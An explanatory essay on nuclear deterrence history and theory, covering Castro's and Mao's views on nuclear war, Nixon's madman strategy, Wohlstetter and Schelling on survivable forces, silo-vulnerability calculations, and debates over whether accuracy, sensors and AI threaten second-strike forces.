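### Castro's letter

In *Fidel Castro's Letter* of 26 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Castro told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He thought an air raid more likely than an invasion. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He called such an invasion the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", however terrible the solution.

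Khrushchev had already agreed to withdraw his missiles when he answered Castro on 30 October, in a letter reprinted in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Castro and Khrushchev, 1962). He called Castro's proposal wrong and wrote that it would start a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would burn first. Communists, he wrote, struggled against imperialism "not in order to die". He then weighed an American attack and a world war against mutual concessions and an American promise not to invade, much as a deterrence theorist would.

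Castro protested that Khrushchev had misunderstood him and blamed either Khrushchev's reading or the translation, Alekseev (1962) reported the next day in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*. Castro said he had meant only a case in which the Americans attacked and Soviet soldiers were dying alongside Cubans. The ambassador answered that the translation was correct and that Moscow had surely noticed this condition, but that even then one should look for other means first. But Khrushchev's reply had left the condition out.

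Castro was still proposing a nuclear first strike in answer to a conventional invasion. In a later letter quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*, he defended this by arguing that whoever struck first with such fast and destructive weapons would gain a considerable advantage. He recalled in 1992 that he had reviewed the October message very carefully, so he had not written it in a fit of temper.

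Some readers take the letter as proof that a national leader can be indifferent to his country's survival. It supports a narrower conclusion.

Castro's proposal applied only if the Americans invaded, and he feared that they might then strike with nuclear weapons. The threat of a loss cannot restrain someone who expects to suffer it whatever he does. We cannot know whether Castro would have ordered a nuclear strike himself, because the Soviets commanded the missiles and it is easier to urge another government to fire than to fire. Khrushchev did have to decide, and he chose survival. His letter is an imperfect record of his reasoning, because he was also defending an unpopular retreat to an angry ally.

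### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

Mao Zedong talked about nuclear war with apparent calm for years. In October 1954 he told Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru that atomic bombs differed from swords and guns only in killing more people. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954) record Nehru's objection that a war might destroy every organized government and leave nobody able to make peace. Mao conceded that the weapons differed in quality, but thought survivors would always form new governments. He also said China needed decades of peace, because a war would upset its whole economic plan.

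Three years later, Mao made his most notorious remarks to Communist leaders from around the world. In *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, Mao (1957) estimated that a nuclear war might kill a third of humanity, or 900 million people, and perhaps half. He called this "very scary" but said that even losing half "would not be that bad", since imperialism would disappear and the population would recover within a century. He was speaking of a hypothetical war that the West forced on the Communist countries. In the same speech, he said the aim was to secure fifteen years of peace by all possible means.

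Mao had reasons to sound fearless. China had no atomic bomb, so the main thing an American nuclear threat could do was frighten him, and he wanted his allies to stop overrating American strength. It is impossible to tell from the speech alone whether he meant it.

Mao's behaviour in 1969 is better evidence. That March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on the decision to attack, although China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles, which the Soviet Union could have destroyed. Mao meant the ambush to deter Soviet aggression, but Moscow saw it as aggression and began hinting at a nuclear strike on China's nuclear facilities.

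Beijing dismissed the hints until 27 August, when the CIA director told reporters that Moscow had been asking other governments how they would react to such a strike. China ordered war preparations at once and agreed to talks two weeks later. Gerson considers this a rare case of nuclear threats forcing a government to negotiate.

Fear then began to distort the Chinese leaders' judgement. They suspected that the Soviet premier's aircraft would bring commandos to Beijing, and later that the next delegation's aircraft might carry nuclear weapons. When an attack they had predicted for 1 October did not come, they took this as a sign that one was near. Mao observed that a single atom bomb could kill many of the leaders gathered in Beijing, and he left for Wuhan. On 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert. Gerson found no evidence that Moscow had ever seriously considered a nuclear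 attack.

So Mao cared about his own survival and that of the party leadership, whatever he felt about the deaths of half of humanity. The episode also supports the psychologists' argument, because Mao's fear made the Soviet threats work but also led his government to put vulnerable missiles on alert against an attack that nobody was preparing.

### Nixon's attempt to seem reckless

President Richard Nixon wanted to survive but tried to look as if he might not care. According to the *madman theory*, an adversary will give way to a leader who seems reckless enough to carry out a threat that would ruin both sides. This works only if the adversary is rational enough to be frightened. In a 1972 conversation later published by the National Security Archive, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger explained that the strategy was to make the other side "think we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further.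 In terms of the inequality, Nixon was trying to raise w by casting doubt on his own rationality.

Nixon appears to have tried feigning irrationality in October 1969, when he secretly ordered American nuclear forces to a higher state of readiness (Burr and Kimball 2002, *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*). Bombers stayed on heightened alert for nearly three weeks, and missile submarines in the Pacific raised their combat readiness. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the operation as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the war in Vietnam.

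That interpretation is plausible but not certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not give a definitive account of the alert. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had not known its purpose. The historian Jeremi Suri recalls in *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* that when he asked Kissinger about the alert more than 35 years later, Kissinger began his answer with "Something had to be done".

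Moscow showed no concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that Soviet leaders may not have cared, may have had too little influence over Hanoi, or may not have noticed. We therefore cannot tell from the alert whether they would have given way to a president they believed to be mad. It does show how hard it is to convey recklessness through a secret military exercise. The Soviet threats against China that summer had worked only after they appeared in newspapers.

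The political scientist Roseanne McManus compared leaders' reputations more broadly in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) and found that a reputation for madness generally weakens deterrence, though it may help in some crises. One likely reason is that few governments would trust a madman to spare them if they held back, and a threat needs that implicit promise, as Schelling pointed out.

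## Forces that could survive a first strike

A country can own thousands of nuclear weapons and still fail to deter an attack, because the attacker will aim at those weapons first. Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written for RAND in 1958 and published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He wrote that to deter an attack means "being able to strike back in spite of it". One old atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft could destroy a whole base of modern jets and missiles, so buying better ones did not solve the problem.

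Wohlstetter was answering, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that if the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer". Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. The Soviet Union could fire about 1,000 missiles at each bomber. Even if each bomber had its own site and a shelter that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

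Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its government must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
5. It must get past fighters and anti-aircraft or anti-missile defences.
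6. It must destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

The losses compound. If 80 percent of a force clears each hurdle, only about 26 percent clears all six.

Making missiles more likely to survive a first strike can make them less effective in retaliation. Designers kept the Minuteman and Polaris missiles small so that the United States could disperse or hide them, but a small missile carries few decoys and a modest warhead. The RAND paper estimated that five half-megaton weapons, missing by two miles on average, would kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had good blast shelters, about sixty would be needed.

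### Bombers on the ground

The argument grew out of the fact that most American bombers of the 1950s lacked the range to attack the Soviet Union without overseas bases, which were close to the enemy. Wohlstetter calculated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against those bases as it could at intercontinental range. Its missiles would also be more than twice as accurate, and the bases would have very little warning. The Air Force had therefore brought many bombers home and kept the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

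Wohlstetter thought the United States was about to repeat the mistake with Thor and Jupiter, its first medium-range missiles, which it planned to station in Europe. Their crews could not keep them fuelled for long because they used liquid oxygen, and press reports suggested they would have no blast shelters. Two governments would also have to agree to any launch. He concluded that, whoever owned them, the missiles could not deter an attack because they could not survive it.

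Analysts still disagree about how much this vulnerability matters. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, distinguishes optimists, who think even a small chance of nuclear retaliation will deter nearly anyone, from pessimists, who want retaliation to be assured because deterrence must also work on an enraged or desperate enemy. At first sight, the inequality supports the optimists, since with the values used earlier and no doubt about who attacked, the threat deters if s is above 2 percent.

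Wohlstetter argued that an attacker compares risks. A Soviet government that faced defeat in a distant war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an imminent American attack might find a first strike less dangerous than the alternatives. He also doubted that retaliation by a few damaged bombers would mean extinction for a country that had lost over 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. He probably worried too much about the American force in particular, since the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons and so had more reason to fear being disarmed, but a vulnerable force on either side endangers both.

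### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling called this danger the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Suppose two countries both prefer peace to any war. The invented values below show what each outcome is worth to one of them, first when both countries' forces are vulnerable and then when both are secure.

| Outcome for one side | Both forces vulnerable | Both forces secure |
|---|---|---|
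| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes while the other waits | −30 | −100 |
| Both strike at once | −70 | −100 |
| It waits while the other strikes | −100 | −100 |

Let p be the chance that the other side is about to strike. With vulnerable forces, waiting is worth −100p on average, and striking is worth −30(1 − p) − 70p, or −30 − 40p. Striking is better once p exceeds one half. Each government is therefore right to strike if it expects the other to strike, and right to wait if it expects the other to wait. If both expect a strike, they fight a war that neither wanted. With secure forces, striking is worth −100 whatever the other side does, so waiting is better unless an attack is certain, in which case the two are equal.

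Schelling found that a small suspicion could not feed on itself until it caused a war if both sides calculated coolly and knew the basic chance that each would attack by mistake or out of madness. Neither side would strike unless that chance was already high enough to justify it. But behaviour changed sharply at that threshold. If, for example, everyone knows there is a 60 percent chance that one side will attack irrationally, the other should strike in self-defence, and the first, knowing this, should strike too, even if its leaders turn out to be sane.

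A gradual spiral begins when fear makes each side more likely to attack by mistake. A frightened government may order its officers to accept weaker evidence of an incoming attack. This makes them more likely to catch a real attack, but also more likely to react to a false alarm. The adversary sees the greater risk and lowers its own standard of evidence, which frightens the first government further.

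Schelling argued that each side gains from the other's security. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

### How to protect a force

*Ground alert* keeps some bombers fuelled and armed, with their crews nearby. It works well against enemy bombers, which take hours to arrive. It works less well against intercontinental missiles, which take about half an hour, and badly against missiles launched from submarines near the coast. A government can launch bombers on an uncertain warning because it can call them back. Under the "fail-safe" procedure, crews turned back unless they received an order to go on. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits Wohlstetter and his colleagues with introducing both this procedure and the basing of missiles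 in hardened silos.

*Airborne alert* keeps armed bombers flying, so that an attack on their bases misses them. It wears out aircraft and crews quickly. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional hearings that American bombers in the late 1950s each averaged 31 flying hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people at the time believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air. Airborne alert also risked accidents. Armed B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, spreading plutonium both times, and the United States then ended the flights.

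*Dispersal* spreads a force over many bases so that one bomb cannot destroy much of it. It also forces an attacker to send a bigger raid, which is easier to detect. But a new base usually costs more than the extra weapon needed to destroy it. Wohlstetter estimated that a $16 million missile could eliminate an unprotected bomber squadron that cost $500 million over five years. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

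*Hardened silos* are underground concrete shafts that protect a missile from anything except a very close explosion. Missiles in silos can stay ready to fire at all times, with good communications and little risk of accidents. But the enemy knows exactly where the silos are, so they protect a missile only as long as the enemy's warheads are too inaccurate to land that close.

*Mobile launchers* travel by road or rail, so the enemy has to find them before it can attack them. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published in International Security, reports that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, even though the coalition controlled the air. Once found, a launcher is much easier to damage than a silo. Governments also hesitate to send nuclear weapons along public roads in peacetime, and Wohlstetter expected America's European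 allies to object.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* explains that light and radio waves do not travel far through seawater, and that changes in temperature, pressure and salinity bend sound, which makes sonar less accurate. But a submarine in port is an easy target, and *International Security* reports that at times during the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Submarines are also hard to contact.

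For most of the Cold War, submarine missiles were too inaccurate to threaten silos. An American submarine warhead of 1985 had only about a 9 percent chance of destroying a silo. This inaccuracy made submarines close to the kind of weapon Schelling preferred, one useful only against cities.

The United States kept all three of its main forces (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines), a combination known as the *triad*. Each had a different weakness, so an attacker would have to solve several problems at once, including timing. Soviet submarines could destroy bombers on the ground within minutes, but only land-based missiles were accurate enough to attack silos, and they took half an hour to arrive. If the Soviet Union fired both together, explosions at the bomber bases would warn the missile crews. If it delayed the submarines' missiles so that all the missiles landed together, the bombers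 would have time to take off.

Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, conclude that a disarming strike by either superpower had become impossible by the mid-1960s, because the targets were too numerous and varied and guidance was too poor. Gavin dates a stable balance somewhat later, but a country's forces can be survivable before its leaders are confident of it.

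### How many silos would survive?

Analysts calculated the danger to silos with a short formula. The chance that one working warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

where

- R is the *lethal radius*, the greatest distance from the silo at which the explosion still destroys it,
- CEP is the *circular error probable*, the median miss distance: half of the warheads land closer than this and half land further away.

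If R equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough, so P is 0.5. The formula assumes that the warheads scatter evenly around the target.

The lethal radius depends on the yield of the warhead and the hardness of the silo, which engineers measure as the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). A common approximation for very hard targets is

R ≈ 485 × (Y/H)^(1/3) metres

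with the yield Y in kilotons and the hardness H in psi. Because of the cube root, a warhead needs eight times the yield to double its lethal radius.

Press gives a worked case from 1985, in which two American Minuteman III warheads attack one Soviet silo. Each has a yield of 335 kilotons and a CEP of 183 metres, and the silo can withstand 3,000 psi. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The lethal radius is 485 × (335/3,000)^(1/3), or about 234 metres.
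2. R/CEP is 234/183, or 1.28, and its square is about 1.63.
3. 0.5^1.63 is about 0.32, so a working warhead has a 68 percent chance of destroying the silo.
4. Some warheads fail. The American military defines *reliability* as the chance that a warhead detonates at its intended point when the enemy does not interfere, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. With a reliability of 80 percent, the chance per warhead falls to 0.8 × 0.68, or 54 percent.
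5. The silo survives two warheads with a chance of 0.46 × 0.46, or 21 percent, so the attack succeeds 79 percent of the time.

Press's own result is also about 79 percent. The 80 percent reliability is an inference, chosen because it reproduces his figure.

An attack on 1,000 such silos would therefore use 2,000 warheads and leave about 210 missiles. If each missile carried ten warheads, as the Soviet SS-18 did, the Soviet Union could retaliate with about 2,100, more than five times the 400 McNamara had thought sufficient.

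Americans worried more about a Soviet first strike. In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system, and American officials warned of a "window of vulnerability". *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) examines a Soviet attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, built to withstand 2,000 psi, using 550-kiloton warheads with a CEP of 250 metres. The table compares its figures with Press's case. The numbers of survivors are calculated from the percentages.

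| Attack on 1,000 silos | Success with one warhead | Success with two | Missiles left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, 1985, all warheads work | 68% | 90% | about 100 |
| American, 1985, 80% work | 54% | 79% | about 210 |
| Soviet, 1983, all warheads work | 63% | 86% | about 140 |
| Soviet, 1983, 75% work | 47% | 72% | about 280 |

Such an attack required far fewer missiles when each missile carried several warheads. One SS-18 could send two warheads at each of five silos and, with a 72 percent chance of destroying each silo, would destroy 3.6 missiles on average. The side that fired first would then use fewer missiles than it destroyed, the reverse of the result in Schelling's missile calculation.

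The attacker could not just add a third and fourth warhead, because the first explosion might destroy the warheads behind it, an effect known as *fratricide*. According to Bunn and Tsipis, the fireball of a 550-kiloton explosion reaches a radius of about a kilometre within ten seconds and starts sucking up debris, and after a minute winds of several hundred kilometres an hour still hold large particles in the air. Planners therefore usually assumed at most two warheads per silo, sent from different missiles so that one failed launch would not spare the target.

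The percentages are also calculated on the assumption that misses are independent, but some errors would affect many warheads in the same way, such as a mistake in the map position of a missile field or an unexpected wind above it. Bunn and Tsipis compare independent errors to 2,000 rolls of a die, which will average out. A shared error is like a single roll, and it might push a whole group of warheads off target. Testing could not rule this out, because a new American missile had only 25 to 30 initial flight tests, all flown from California to an atoll in the Pacific rather than over the Arctic. Bunn and Tsipis conclude that Soviet leaders could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American land-based missiles.

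Others were less reassured, and they disagreed mostly about what to put into the formula. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, reconstructed how Wohlstetter and two other experts had estimated, during the 1969 debate on missile defence, how many Minutemen would survive. Late in the Cold War, *ICBM vulnerability*, an article in the American Journal of Physics, judged that American silos might still survive an attack but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. Accuracy was the main reason. In the 1985 case, doubling the yield raises the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo from 68 to 83 percent, while halving the CEP raises it to 99 percent.

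American missile silos were vulnerable to a Soviet first strike, as the "window of vulnerability" argument held, but this did little to weaken deterrence. Land-based missiles made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces, and a Soviet leader who destroyed all of them would still have faced retaliation from American submarines.

### Orders that could survive too

The triad gave the United States three forces that were unlikely to fail together, but all three depended on someone being able to order them to fire. Getting that order through was Wohlstetter's third hurdle. He thought it especially hard for submarines and airborne bombers, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the centres that sent the messages.

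Press (2019) estimates in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that even the United States probably has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of targets among its weapons. An attack on leaders and their communications, known as *decapitation*, may therefore look like a way to disarm an enemy with few warheads. Even a short delay in detecting the attack, reaching a decision or passing on the order might give other warheads time to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos. For the same reason, a government that loses contact with a few command posts may take this for the start of a first strike.

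Governments protected their command systems in some of the same ways they protected their weapons. They built deep bunkers and duplicate radio links, and from 1961 to 1990 the United States kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock, with a general on board to take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Under launch on warning, leaders could send the order before the warheads arrived. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead.

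They could also *predelegate*, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower secretly did this for several senior commanders in the late 1950s, in case an attack left no time or means to reach him. Predelegation makes decapitation less attractive, because killing the other side's leaders would no longer prevent retaliation and would also kill the people who could order their forces to stop. But it allows more people to start a nuclear war, and they would have to judge under extremely difficult conditions whether one had already begun.

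Dispersing weapons has a similar effect even without a formal order. Press points out that a scattered force protects a country from decapitation only if people outside the top leadership are physically able to launch it, which raises the risk of unauthorized use. American missile submarines were the clearest case. For most of the Cold War, their missiles had no lock that needed a code from shore, so the crews could have retaliated even after Washington was destroyed. To prevent an unauthorized launch, the navy relied on procedures that required several officers to act together.

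## Whether more accurate weapons and better sensors undo the stalemate

Once both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, neither could win a nuclear war by building more of them. According to the *nuclear revolution thesis*, secure second-strike forces make victory between nuclear powers impossible and so transform their politics. Jervis gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*.

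In earlier wars, a larger army gave a government more leverage in bargaining and a better chance of winning. But D'Ambruoso (2021) explains in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that a few surviving hydrogen bombs can ruin a country however many the other side has left, so a small force is about as useful as a large one. Jervis added that people usually mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, which favours the side defending what it already has. A government that starts a crisis to change the status quo should therefore expect to come off worse.

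Jervis predicted peace between the superpowers, few crises and restraint in bargaining. Avey (2023) lists further implications: security should be easy to achieve, arms racing should end, and allies and strategic territory should matter less.

Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, separates the theory's military prediction, that nobody has a reason to strike first or build up, from its political prediction, that nobody risks a war or a crisis. The political prediction held up fairly well. Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, noted that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. The military prediction held up badly, because both sides kept adding warheads, improving accuracy and hunting submarines long after each could destroy the other. Green raised this puzzle, as did Lieber and Press in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*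 (2020).

### Did leaders think they could escape?

One explanation is that governments never believed the stalemate would last. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) used archives to trace how American and Soviet officials judged their vulnerability. She found that the technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government reached a lasting consensus that the stalemate was inescapable. Each kept trying to escape it by building new forces or changing its strategy. In *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (1985) similarly concluded from declassified records that American target plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s, though he left open whether civilian leaders would ever have ordered such an attack.

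Some American estimates of Soviet aims are better evidence of what Americans feared than of what Soviet leaders believed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, describes how Team B, a panel set up in 1976 to question American intelligence, influenced official estimates that Moscow wanted to be able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". The Soviet Union denied that it was seeking a counterforce capability.

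*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that American hopes of escaping the stalemate had some basis, because the United States became much better at tracking submarines and mobile missiles than most experts realized. This matters because a defender of the thesis can answer that leaders misunderstood their situation, and that the archives show only that they hoped to escape, not that they could have. The United States listened for submarines with fixed underwater microphones and arrays towed behind ships, and it intercepted Soviet signals from the ground and from orbit. Soviet submarines were relatively noisy, and many were easier to track because they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. In the 1980s the US Navy adopted a strategy that openly targeted Soviet missile submarines. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings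 of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes its aim as putting pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to its frequent use of "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The US Navy trailed Soviet submarines, but nobody has shown that it could have sunk them all within minutes while other forces destroyed the silos, bombers and mobile launchers.

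The competition also helped maintain the stalemate. By Leitenberg's account, much of the American counterforce advantage disappeared from the mid-1970s onward because the Soviet Union had built more missiles, put several warheads on each and hardened its silos. This is closer to Wohlstetter's view than to Jervis's, because on this account both sides had to keep spending to preserve the stalemate.

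### What accuracy changes

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear forces have become harder to protect. Accurate weapons can destroy hardened sites, better sensors make forces harder to hide, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets to destroy.

By 2010 the median miss distance of American ballistic missiles had fallen from 183 metres to between 90 and 120, according to Press. The silo formula shows how much this matters. Take the same 335-kiloton warhead and the same 3,000 psi silo as before, but with a miss distance of 120 metres:

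1. The lethal radius is still about 234 metres.
2. R/CEP is now 234/120, or 1.95, and its square is about 3.8.
3. 0.5^3.8 is about 0.07, so a working warhead has a 93 percent chance of destroying the silo, up from 68 percent.
4. If 80 percent of warheads work, the chance is 74 percent with one warhead and 93 percent with two.

Press's own estimate is that two warheads would destroy a silo about 96 percent of the time, which would require a reliability of about 86 percent. An attack on 1,000 silos would once have left about 210 missiles and would now leave between 40 and 70. Even 40 missiles with ten warheads each would carry 400 warheads, the number McNamara thought sufficient.

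American missiles have since received a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion. Press treats this as equivalent to cutting the miss distance further, to about 60 metres. The table applies the formula to an attack on 200 silos, assuming the same warhead, 80 percent reliability and independent errors.

| Median miss distance | Missiles left after one warhead per silo | After two | After three |
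|---|---|---|---|
| 183 metres | 92 | 42 | 19 |
| 120 metres | 52 | 13 | 3 |
| 60 metres | 40 | 8 | 2 |

At an accuracy of 60 metres, almost every warhead that explodes destroys its target silo, and missiles survive because a warhead failed. This greatly reduces the problem of fratricide, in which debris from one explosion damages the next warhead, because the next warhead is probably needed only if the first did not explode and so threw up no debris. Press therefore thinks an attacker could now send three or more warheads at each target. He argues that this makes it possible, for the first time since the 1950s, to disarm an enemy with many targets.

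More accurate warheads can also have much lower yields. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a target grows with the cube root of its yield, so halving the miss distance allows a warhead with an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. Press counts two such halvings since 1985, which would cut the required yield to one sixty-fourth. But his figures for the miss distance, 183 and 60 metres, imply a cut to about one twenty-eighth, so that 12 kilotons could replace 335.

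Destroying a silo used to require a ground burst, but a very accurate warhead can destroy one by exploding above it, with little or no fallout. An attack on nuclear forces might then kill far fewer than the 8 to 12 million people killed in McKinzie and colleagues' simulation, and a leader might find it easier to order. Press expects that conventional weapons will eventually be able to carry out much of such an attack.

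Submarine missiles have changed the most. The chance that one of their warheads would destroy a silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent, according to the policy brief in International Security. Schelling would have preferred these missiles to be useful only against cities, but they could now also hit silos and bomber bases in the same few minutes, which removes the timing problem that had protected a mixed force.

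The argument that more accurate weapons undo the stalemate is fairly strong, because engineers can measure accuracy in test flights and silos do not move. But nobody has tested a salvo of hundreds of warheads, and the shared errors that Bunn and Tsipis described could still make such an attack fail. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates of American missile losses were greatly exaggerated because they ignored such uncertainties.

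### What sensors change

An accurate warhead is of little use if the attacker cannot find the target. Press argues that finding targets is becoming easier too. Drones and unattended ground sensors now supplement satellites and aircraft. Instruments can detect vapours leaking from a building, and radar satellites can follow moving vehicles. Some platforms watch a site continuously, while older ones took occasional photographs, and computers can sort through far more of the data. He also mentions quantum sensors as a future possibility, and reports that even sceptics expect fairly mature ones in about a decade.

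Lieber and Press summarized their case for physicists in the newsletter *Physics and Society* in January 2018, and two critical letters followed. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, both then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), accepted the point about accuracy but thought it had limited importance, because analysts had known for decades that silos were vulnerable and only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in them. (China has since built large silo fields.) The argument therefore depended on sensors, and Carr and MacDonald objected that Lieber and Press had only listed technologies that help the side doing the searching. They argued that hiders would improve as well, for example by jamming sensors or attacking satellites.

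Lieber and Press replied that accuracy matters well beyond silos, because many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and control them from hardened command posts. They agreed that countermeasures can work, but expected rich countries to manage them better than poor ones. A 1976 article by John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had listed the breakthroughs that a disarming strike would need, and Lieber and Press wrote that all of them had since happened.

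Carr and MacDonald made the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. We cannot judge from a list of sensor improvements whether the hiders or the seekers are winning without also modeling what the hiders do, as two studies of mobile launchers have done.

### Mobile launchers

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined a force of about 20 truck-mounted Chinese DF-31 missiles. He assumed that an American submarine-launched missile would take 14 minutes to arrive. In that time, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel 14 kilometres, putting it anywhere in a circle of about 600 square kilometres if roads led in every direction. At half the speed, the circle would be a quarter of the size. Li concluded that, even on assumptions that favoured China, the United States had enough warheads to cover such areas and destroy all 20 launchers, provided it knew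 where each launcher was when it fired.

Fairly simple countermeasures could prevent a proposed American system of radar satellites from following the trucks continuously, so Li thought that neither government could be fully confident of an advantage.

MacDonald (2021), Carr's co-author, reached a similar conclusion in the doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek* by simulating satellite orbits and nuclear attacks. Tracking mobile missiles by radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the missiles' owner could defeat the system with cheap or already available measures. MacDonald thought such satellites were unlikely to meaningfully disrupt strategic stability.

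An attacker that cannot prevent all retaliation might still hope to limit the damage it suffers. Milne calculated that the United States and China are mutually vulnerable, but that the United States might be able to reduce its losses under some conditions. Experts and former officials in both countries told her much the same about the present situation, but were unsure whether it would last.

### Submarines

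The other letter came from Alvin Saperstein of Wayne State University, who objected that Lieber and Press had not shown any significant threat to missile submarines. He thought that the known laws of physics would let enough of them survive to retaliate. The debate continued in International Security with Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019), *New Era or New Error?*

Lieber and Press answered Saperstein that submarines had not been safe in the past, as the trailing of Soviet boats showed. They added that new American submarines would have to evade whatever sensors exist over the next 30 to 40 years. They are right about the past, but those Soviet boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, while American submarines have direct access to two oceans. If submarines become easier to find, Russia and China will probably be affected first.

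AI could speed this up, a possibility that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A navy could search for submarines by using machine learning to combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites that scan for wakes, while underwater drones patrolled between the sensors. Searching for mobile launchers suits AI even better, because it means recognizing patterns in more images than human analysts can examine.

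They doubted that better sensors would be enough to undo the stalemate. Drones have limited endurance, and it is hard to receive their reports without revealing their location. A navy would also have to place many of its sensors in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier, and a decoy can be as simple as a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. On land, an army can hang netting over roads or build dummy launchers.

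*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper acknowledges that there is "no sound ability to project" how far AI will speed up science. Its most concrete example is that AI might help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

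Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, models a new kind of sensor that would detect submarines by the antineutrinos their reactors emit. These particles pass through seawater, and no shielding can stop them. They pass through detectors almost as easily, so a detector has to be enormous. The modelled detector contains 20,000 tonnes of liquid and is moored in the Strait of Gibraltar. A submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor, passing about 3 kilometres away at 18 knots, would produce an average of 1.6 signals, against a background of 0.1. If two signals triggered an alarm, the detector would catch the submarine 51 percent of the time.

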